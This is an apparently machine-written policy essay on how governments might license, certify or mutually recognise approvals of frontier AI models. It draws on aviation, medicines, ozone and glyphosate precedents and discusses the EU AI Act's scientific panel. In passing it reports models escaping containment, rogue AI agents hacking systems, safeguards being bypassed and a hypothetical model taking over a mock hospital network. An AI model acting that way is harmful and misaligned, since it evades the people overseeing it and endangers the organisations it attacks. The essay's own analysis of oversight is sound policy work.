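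Import bans must also comply with trade law. In 1989, Congress banned shrimp imports from countries unless the American government certified that they protected sea turtles from fishing nets. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, because it had demanded essentially the same rules from every country and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. They accepted a revised version in 2001. An AI organisation should therefore certify any national system that works as well as its standard, even if its rules differ, and offer every state the same terms.

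### What aviation audits can enforce

Trager and colleagues also drew on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Governments adopt minimum safety standards through ICAO under the Chicago Convention of 1944, and a country that departs from a standard must notify the others. Since 1999, ICAO auditors have checked whether each member country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way of correcting the faults they find. The auditors do not certify airlines or aircraft.

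In early 2015, ICAO auditors found serious gaps in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO publicly flagged a "significant safety concern". In December, the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

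ICAO grounded nobody during those two years. Its auditors supplied a finding that other governments trusted, and those governments controlled the airports. AI regulators would have less leverage, because a model can reach users over the internet, whereas an aircraft has to land somewhere. An audit is also a poor guide to the safety of any single product, since a country with excellent laws and inspectors can still approve a dangerous aircraft or model.

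### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition needs no new organisation. Each state approves models under its own law. Regulators study one another's methods and, if satisfied, agree to accept one another's approvals, though each keeps the right to suspend an approval in an emergency. The Chicago Convention works partly this way, since countries must accept one another's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum.

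When regulators rely on each other's approvals, one regulator's mistake can spread to the others. The American aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and regulators elsewhere relied heavily on its work. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and then Europe grounded the plane before the United States did, and European regulators later insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Regulators limited the damage by using their right to suspend an approval, but only after they had evidence from two crashes.

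There are hardly any frontier model approvals to recognise yet. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but does not require them to get approval before release, and the American bills are not law. China comes closest, having required companies since 2023 to submit a security assessment and register public chatbots before launch. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a Canadian regulator would learn little from a Chinese approval about whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

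A more modest agreement could take effect sooner. Since 2019, the United States and the EU have relied on each other's inspections of most medicine factories, while each still decides which medicines to approve. AI regulators could likewise accept one another's test results and still decide for themselves which models to approve.

### A model from outside the agreement

Suppose 30 countries have joined an agreement, and a company in a country outside it wants to offer them a new model that runs on the company's own servers.

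Under direct licensing, the company can apply even though its government has not joined. But its government can forbid it to hand over the model, a realistic worry given that the White House asked two companies to keep their models from British testers. If the authority refuses a licence or never gets the evidence, members can fine the company's local offices and order internet providers and app stores to block the service. A determined user can still connect through a server in another country.

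Under certification, members would have to keep out a model whose home state has no certificate, even if it were the safest in the world. They would also have to keep out accounting software that relied on it. The company that developed the model could press its government to adopt the standards, or move its development to a certified country.

Under mutual recognition, approval from the company's home country has no effect. But the company can apply to any one member's regulator, and approval there would open all 30 markets. The company would presumably choose the quickest or most lenient regulator. Members could guard against this by giving the other regulators three weeks to object.

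The company's decision to apply depends largely on money. It gains by applying if

s × R > C

where R is the revenue it expects from the model, s is the share of that revenue that comes from member countries, and C is the cost of the review, including the delay. If R is $20 billion and C is $500 million, the company will apply as long as members supply more than 2.5% of the revenue. A group of middle-sized economies could therefore attract companies fairly easily. Attracting their governments is harder, because a government also thinks about military rivals and its own freedom to act.

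Members also lose access to any model they shut out. If they refuse one model a licence, they can buy a competitor's. But if they refuse to certify the United States, they lose most of the leading models at once, and the US government knows this, so the threat is hard to believe. A coalition that includes neither the United States nor China should probably start with licences or shared test results and leave certification until one of them has joined.

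In all three cases, the company can go on selling the model elsewhere. Someone in a non-member country could then use it to attack a hospital in a member country.

### Downloadable weights

Now suppose that the same company publishes the model's weights without applying for a licence. The authority cannot prevent the release by refusing one. Members can order websites to remove the file and forbid businesses to use it, but this would stop the hospitals from using the model without stopping the attackers.

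Certification does little better against a model that has already been published. Customs officials cannot tell which model helped to write a program, so a ban on products that contain the model would be nearly impossible to enforce. Cutting off the supply of chips could slow the training of a successor, but people outside the certified countries could keep running the published model because, as Trager and colleagues note, using a model takes little computing power compared with building it.

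Mutual recognition could make matters worse when a model's weights are published. If one lenient regulator approves publication, the weights become available in every country, including those that would have objected, and their right to suspend the approval is useless. A mutual recognition agreement should exclude published weights from automatic recognition and require a large majority of the regulators to consent before publication.

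Only a government with power over the developer can reliably stop it from uploading a model's weights. American and Chinese companies have both released the weights of capable models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so an agreement covering weights needs both countries. Without them, members can only strengthen their own computer systems and hope for some warning.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched the call for control of frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission. They made three requests:

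1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

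The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call for global oversight. The call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. Its signatories want mandatory testing, but they did not ask for models to require approval before release or say who could forbid a release after a bad result. The new institution they propose would convene governments but could not make decisions for them.

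In July, the EU gave a statement at the first global meeting on AI governance. The statement, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), praised the UN's scientific panel as a source of facts for policymakers but did not call for an international regulator.

### Washington and Beijing

At the Security Council in September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). A few days earlier, Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports. His administration's AI accord is between Washington and six American companies.

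The Americans are more willing to deal with China directly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the two presidents' agreement in September. By mid-November, an emergency mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials had planned to discuss warnings about safety problems and ways of testing advanced models in talks that month.

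Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced new limits on remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed.

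A working channel would help the two governments warn each other about an escaped model. It would give them no power over each other's companies, and other countries might not hear about the incident.

Each country is also gathering partners. On 15 November, the State Department announced that the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, Japan and India, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, under which they will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The declaration resembles the export half of the certification plan, but it ties access to chips to security and trade interests rather than to how well a country regulates AI. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the September call.

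China has backed a new treaty organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and the number later rose to 38, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Its members will exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education projects. The listed tasks do not include approving models, so China's support for international governance has not so far required it to give up any control over its own companies.

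### Paris, Bridgetown and the UN

The Paris call of November goes further than the September one in some respects, because companies signed it too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that they and the governments committed to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Oversight therefore remains national, though the word "recognized" leaves room for one country to accept another's standards. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could supervise models in different ways. Mutual recognition fits that view better than a single licence would.

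dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the number of national leaders backing the Paris call has since grown from 6 to 18, and that Macron now wants companies to accept its principles as a condition of market access. That condition would make the voluntary call much more like the regime Trager and colleagues proposed. France could hardly impose it alone, because the EU sets most of the rules for its single market.

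Macron suggested this in a video message to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the UN co-hosted in late November. There, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he urged them to have safeguards in place within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build support for the global dialogue in May 2027.

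Many governments are more worried about being left without AI than about a dangerous release. In November, a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Western states voted against it. Russia said the resolution's aims included widening access for developing countries and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. A treaty that only restricted models would have little appeal for the 79 states that supported the resolution. That is a good reason for the IAIO or a sister organisation to share safe AI technology as well, as Trager and colleagues suggest.

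Past negotiations give little reason to expect a quick agreement. UN members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 and recently suffered another setback in negotiating a binding treaty, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. An agreement on civilian AI may be easier because armies would not have to give anything up, but most of the same governments would have to agree.

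### The suspension of Fable 5

Months before these meetings, the United States had shown that one government could stop a model worldwide. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

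Two Dutch members of parliament responded within days with a motion, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026). They wrote that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions, and asked the government to work with European partners to improve the conditions for building frontier models, including computing power, research and talent.

Members of parliament also sent the government 23 questions. In a reply dated 31 August, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026), the state secretary confirmed that Dutch and other European users had lost access to the models because of an American decision that Europe had no say in and no right to appeal. The US government had not told the Dutch government in advance.

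State secretary Aerdts also acknowledged that Europe had no model as good as Fable or Mythos. But the restrictions had ended, and Aerdts said that losing a single model would do little harm to Dutch competitiveness because good alternatives were available. Freely downloadable models were coming close to the best closed ones. Some organisations had used Mythos to find weaknesses in their software, but independent research suggested that other models could often do this too. Aerdts added that future suspensions could have different effects, since nobody knew how the market would develop.

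Parliament asked whether the government and the operators of vital infrastructure had a plan for the next time. Aerdts answered that each organisation was responsible for its own continuity plan. Aerdts added that any government preparations were too sensitive to discuss in public, though the government could brief members of parliament confidentially. The Netherlands had no AI safety institute, and the government was still studying whether to create one.

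### Whether the suspension helps the case for international approval

The American government was able to take a product away from users worldwide without a treaty or a panel, because it had power over the company and the company controlled the servers the model ran on. The order would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the model's weights.

The suspension is also a good reason to have a proper procedure. The government meant to restrict foreigners but also cut off its own citizens. The case raised questions about what evidence supported the order and how anyone could have it reviewed. An approval authority that gave written reasons and heard appeals, including from users abroad, would have made it easier to tell whether the danger justified the disruption.

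An international licence would not have prevented the suspension of Fable 5. Even if 30 countries had approved the model, the United States could still have ordered its own company to stop supplying them. To protect themselves, members would need a separate promise from the governments of developers' home countries. They might ask those governments to give notice before suspending a model, to share the evidence, and to accept a quick outside review.

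The Dutch response suggests that governments are first looking for other kinds of protection. The Dutch government plans to strengthen Dutch and European AI and to secure access to AI that has no European equivalent. It has expressed conditional interest in a French and German plan to build competitive European models. In summer 2026, it also joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance behind the November declaration, saying that this would improve economic security, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). None of these measures gives an international body authority, but the Dutch still want international rules. Their AI strategy, which NL Digital Government summarises, calls for agreements on risks such as the misuse of advanced models, and their prime minister signed both the September and Paris calls.

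For now, the suspension probably makes binding international approval less likely. The United States learned that it can act quickly without sharing power, and other countries gained a reason to spend money on their own models. If they succeed, more governments will have developers to regulate, and each may resist outside control of its own developers. In the longer term, the same investment could help an agreement, because countries with good models could more credibly threaten to shut out others.

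A promise to explain suspensions would be a much easier first request than a treaty on licensing. The United States could keep its power to switch off a model but agree to give its partners' safety institutes the technical reasons within a week. The institutes could then check whether the replacement models used by their countries' hospitals had the same weakness.

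## Dividing the scientific opinion from the decision

Governments that agreed on binding approval would also have to decide whether the scientists who examine a model should permit or forbid its release. Scientists can estimate how dangerous a model is, but whether to accept that danger is a value judgement, as is setting a threshold, and voters cannot remove a panel of experts whose values they dislike.

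Lawmakers can connect the two judgements in four main ways. The panel can give advice that nobody has to act on. It can send a regulator an alert, which the regulator must at least consider. It can write a scientific opinion on every model and leave the decision to officials or governments. Or a single agency can both assess the model and decide.

### One test result under each arrangement

Suppose that six weeks before a model's planned release, an institute finds that the model, with its filters off, takes over a mock hospital network in 30 of 100 attempts. The agreed threshold is 20%. The company replies that the filters will stop nearly all attackers, and it wants to keep the release date.

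If the panel only advises, it may never see the result, because neither the institute nor the company has to send it. If the institute does send it, the panel can write to the company, warn governments or publish a brief. The UN's scientific panel took about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, and at that pace a brief on this model would come out two or three weeks after the release. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the Secretary-General strongly supported the brief and encouraged experts from companies and safety institutes to engage further, but nobody was obliged to act. The European Commission is also free to disregard its scientific and ethics advisers. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they urged Europe in November to build up its capacity to evaluate AI independently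 of the companies.

Under an alert system, the panel votes to warn a regulator, which must open a case or dismiss the warning by a deadline. If the regulator opens a case, it can demand the logs, repeat the test and restrict the model. If it accepts the company's account of the filters, it dismisses the warning. The company can release the model unless the regulator stops it in time.

If the law requires an opinion on every case, the company has to wait for the panel's opinion before releasing its model. The panel reads the company's file and the institute's logs and has experts attack the filters. It might conclude that the model is safe enough for vetted hospitals and security teams but not for everyone. Officials or governments then decide, and they can overrule the panel after receiving its opinion.

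When a single agency both tests a model and decides whether to approve it, the testers work for the official who makes the decision. She can question them and set conditions for approval on the same day. But if she approves the model, outsiders may not be able to tell whether her scientists trusted its safety filters or she thought the remaining danger was tolerable.

| Arrangement | Must the company wait? | Who can stop the model | Main weakness | Working example |
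|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | No | A government, under its own law | Nobody has to act | The UN's scientific panel |
| Expert alert | No | The regulator that receives the alert | The regulator may dismiss it or act too late | EU AI Act |
| Opinion on each case | Yes | Officials or governments | They may delay or overrule the opinion | EU medicines law, Montreal Protocol |
| Single agency | Yes | The agency | Science and policy are hard to tell apart | The FDA |

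### Alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU already has a scientific panel on AI, made up of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Under Article 90 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

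The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start work on an alert themselves, and a majority of the panel, or 31 members, must vote to send it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, then has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. It can demand documents and evaluate the model. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

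The AI Office's obligation is weak. The Act says only that the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. The two-week period also begins only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first.

The panel cannot demand documents from a company. The member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, but only with the support of a third of the members (20). The AI Office has two weeks to consider the request and may refuse it, for instance to protect trade secrets. If it agrees, only that member and two colleagues may read what the company sends. The other 28 members needed for an alert would have to vote based on what those three tell them.

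In the hospital case, the panel would need two weeks for its request, perhaps two more for the company to answer, and another two for the AI Office to consider the alert. Those six weeks would end on the day of release. The panel could save four weeks by sending the alert without the company's documents, but its case would be weaker.

The panel also depends on the regulator it is supposed to alert. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission chooses the members and appoints the chair on their recommendation. It pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they are apparently not paid for alerts they start on their own initiative.

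National governments also influenced the selection. According to Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, they pressed the Commission to include at least one expert from each member state and to reserve 48 of the 60 seats for Europeans. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country could supply a specialist in the most advanced models, though the rule lets the Commission leave a country out if no candidate qualifies.

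### What the EU has done since August 2026

The alert system had a poor start. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own full powers began. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate companies, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late August, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Some concerned safety, security and outside testing, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not properly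 disclosed their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, then helped write further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office sent these on 6 November, asking about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and the panel's meeting of 23 November but mentions no qualified alert, so the panel has apparently not sent one.

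The panel may still have been useful. A regulator that already wants to investigate doesn't need an alert, and good questions from specialists may help it more. An alert would matter most if the AI Office were reluctant to act, and nobody has yet seen how it would respond in that case.

The law's scope is also uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, an alert about the hospital model might reach a regulator that could do little until the company released it.

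### Opinions on medicines

EU medicines law requires a scientific opinion before the decision. For a drug that needs approval across the EU, the company applies to the European Medicines Agency, where a committee of experts nominated by the member states assesses the drug. Two members lead the review with separate teams. The committee has 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, so the company cannot win approval by withholding data. Members who disagree with the majority can have their reasons recorded.

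The company can ask the committee to re-examine a negative opinion, with different members in the lead. The Commission makes the final decision after consulting the member states, normally within 67 days of the opinion. It nearly always follows the committee's opinion, and must explain in detail if it departs from it.

The review of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, shows both the strengths and the drawback of this arrangement. In July 2024, the committee recommended refusal because the drug slowed the disease only slightly and could cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. After the company appealed, the committee recommended approval in November for a smaller group of patients, excluding those whose genes put them at the greatest risk. The Commission then asked whether newer safety data changed this view. The committee said in February 2025 that they did not, and the Commission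 approved the drug in April, five months after the positive opinion.

An AI company would find it hard to accept a five-month wait after the scientific review was finished, since the leading model may change three times in that period. A law for AI could give the decision-maker two weeks to act and let the panel's opinion take effect if he did nothing. This would differ from automatically approving a model whose review was unfinished, because the panel would already have completed its review.

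### Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments decide after hearing from experts. Richer countries agreed to stop making and importing methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, by 2005. A government can still apply each January for an exemption for a critical use, such as growing strawberries in a region where nothing else works. Specialists from industry, universities and governments check whether a workable alternative exists, and the treaty's technical panel recommends how much to allow. The member governments decide in the autumn.

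This worked badly at first. In November 2003, governments could not agree on exemptions for 2005, partly because the United States wanted so much, so they held a special meeting the following March. The United States got about a third of its 1991 level. Governments also argued about how the specialists worked, and revised the specialists' procedures later in 2004. But requests then shrank as alternatives improved, and the last American exemption was for 2016.

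The treaty's technical panel could say that an alternative worked without deciding how much hardship farmers should bear, and governments could make concessions to the United States without asking scientists to change their findings. An AI panel would benefit from the same division, but the treaty's ten months from request to decision would be too long for a model that its developer wants to sell in six weeks.

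### The case for separating them

Scientists who do not approve models have no past approvals to defend. Suppose an agency approves the hospital model for release, and a test a month later shows the filters are weak. The agency's director would have to admit a mistake to publish the result, so an independent panel could publish it more easily. If a separate panel's opinion is public, people can also see when someone overrules it.

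Separation also protects scientists from some of the lobbying. If a model earns $20 billion a year, an eight-week delay costs its developer about $3 billion in sales. The developer will therefore lobby whoever decides, and so may its government. Soares reports that after the EU fined Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Commissioners can expect such threats as part of their job, but a computer scientist on a two-year appointment should not have to consider the risk of a trade war when judging test results.

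This protection is only partial, because companies lobby whoever really makes the decision. The Commission so rarely departs from the medicines committee's opinion that a drug company has good reason to focus on persuading the committee. Companies would lobby a separate AI panel in the same way if ministers always followed its advice.

Companies may also speak more freely to people who cannot block their products, and there is some support for this. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model, which Britain's institute had already tested. The British institute cannot forbid a release, but its greater experience and earlier relationship with the companies could also explain its access. Anthropic still withheld a later model from it.

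Companies tell regulators about some incidents. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official who said both companies had told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public heard of them. At the time, the Commission's power to fine them was about to begin. By November, however, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was saying that the companies had sent incident reports but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to monitor agents might fix that, but more trust would not.

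### The case for combining them

The main advantage of a combined agency is access to evidence. Carpenter and Ezell argued that companies run the tests a regulator wants because the regulator can refuse their product. An advisory panel has to rely on companies' goodwill, and the EU's panel has to ask another office to request evidence from the company.

The medicines committee gets the company's full data even though it doesn't make the final decision, because no medicine can be approved until the committee has given an opinion. Scientists therefore need a guaranteed place in the approval process more than they need the final say.

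A single agency has a clearer advantage in speed. When one body passes a case to another, new people have to read the file and may ask questions that the first group has already answered. The decision-maker would also need its own staff who understand the opinion, and few people specialise in testing frontier models. A separate panel could limit the delay by having its rapporteur brief the decision-maker while the tests are still running.

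Supporters of combining the two roles also want to prevent politicians from ignoring the science. Combining them does not guarantee this, because the head of an agency can overrule her own scientists. In 2021, the FDA approved another Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. People knew about the disagreement because the advisers had met and voted in public. If the doubts had come only from staff inside the agency, outsiders would have learned less about them and learned it later.

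A better way to keep advice from being ignored is a rule that makes any decision to override it publicly visible. A decision-maker who wanted to release the hospital model against the panel's opinion could be required to publish beforehand which finding they rejected and why or, if they disagreed only about how much risk to accept, to say so.

### The dispute over glyphosate

In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises on whether the EU should allow pesticides, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. Many people assumed that one of the two agencies had to be incompetent or corrupt.

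IARC and EFSA had partly answered different questions. IARC assesses whether something can cause cancer under some circumstances (the hazard), not how likely cancer is at the doses people receive (the risk). Regulators have to consider those doses. IARC also looked at studies of the weedkillers farmers spray, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA's conclusion concerned glyphosate alone.

The same confusion could easily arise over the hospital model. With the filters off, it succeeds in 30% of attempts, which is a measure of hazard. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the filters, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

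0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003

or 0.3%. One body could call the model dangerous and another could call the product fairly safe, and both would be right. A law should therefore tell the panel which question to answer, and the panel should publish both numbers. The 1% would also need frequent checking as attackers learn.

The difference between hazard and risk only partly explains why IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate. EFSA also judged the hazard itself to be unlikely, so the two bodies disagreed about the evidence as well. IARC relied on publicly available studies, while EFSA also had unpublished studies from the manufacturers.

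Access to companies' studies gave the regulators more evidence, as supporters of combination would expect. But outsiders could not check those studies, which made EFSA's conclusion harder to trust. In 2019, an EU court ordered EFSA to release more of them, and since 2021 EU law has required it to publish most of the studies that companies submit. Published research was not always independent either. In 2025, a journal retracted an influential review that had found glyphosate safe, because of evidence that employees of Monsanto, which made glyphosate, had secretly helped to write the review.

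The case also suggests that an advisory body may not be able to stay out of politics. IARC could not ban anything, but its classification led California to list glyphosate as a cause of cancer, and thousands of Americans with cancer cited it when they sued Monsanto. The company attacked IARC's methods, and members of the US Congress questioned its American funding. A nonbinding finding can cost a company billions if laws and lawsuits rely on it. An AI panel that called a model dangerous should expect similar attacks, even if it had no power over the release.

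EFSA's opinion did not settle the decision. The Commission first proposed to renew glyphosate's approval for up to 15 years, but the member states could not agree. In 2017, enough of them accepted a five-year renewal. In 2023, they were divided again, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. A single agency might have decided sooner, but opponents probably would not have accepted its answer more readily.

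If EFSA and another EU or national body disagree seriously about the science, a European rule requires them to resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document that explains it. The rule did not bind IARC, which is an international body. It would be worth copying in an AI treaty, which could apply it to the panel, national institutes and regulators. A minister who received two conflicting opinions would then also be told whether the cause was different data, questions or judgement.

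### Whether a panel can gain powers later

Some supporters of a fact-finding panel hope it will lead to something stronger. The IPAIS proposal mentioned further cooperation, and the leaders who made the September call want to build on existing mechanisms.

The ozone treaties are the best precedent. In 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and exchange information but set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, they agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol. In 1992, they asked their technical panel, which had been writing reports, to review requests for exemptions as well, but governments still made the decisions.

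A crisis can also widen a body's powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997, the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. Each country chooses whether to accept it. About 140 have, but Brazil and Argentina have not.

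But a panel's role does not automatically grow. The IPCC still has no power over any government. It has kept the same basic task for decades because governments wanted it to and negotiated their climate commitments elsewhere.

The prospect of growth can keep governments out from the start. A government gains by joining a fact-finding panel if

V > q × L

where V is what the panel's work is worth to it, q is the chance that the panel later gains power over it without its consent, and L is the loss it would then expect. If L is 20 times V, a government that sees more than a 5% chance of this should stay out.

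The founders can bring q close to zero by requiring a separate agreement for any new power, which binds only the states that ratify it. The ozone and nuclear agreements worked this way. For example, governments could join the Vienna Convention on ozone without accepting the limits that followed. But the countries with the leading AI companies could then support the panel and refuse every later agreement.

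Even this assurance might not win over the present American government. At the General Assembly in September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*. His government had already voted against the UN's scientific panel, which has no power over anybody. In January 2026, he ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, even though that body had gone decades without regulatory power. If the founders of an AI panel ruled out ever seeking stronger powers in order to satisfy Washington, they might get nothing in return.

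Other governments see possible growth as a reason to join. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports the September call and that Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

A developer that tells a fact-finding panel about a weakness in 2027 may worry that the panel will gain the power to license models and use the information against it in a licensing case in 2030. The panel's founders could prohibit such use, except when the company has left a danger uncorrected.

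The UN's panel could expand its role, as the ozone panel did, and give opinions on particular models while governments or national regulators still decide whether to approve them. The General Assembly would first have to change the panel's mandate, which covers only existing research, and give it a way to obtain test results. The panel would also need far more staff. If ten developers each released three new models a year, it would have to finish one opinion roughly every twelve days, whereas its 40 members took a month and a half to write their first report.
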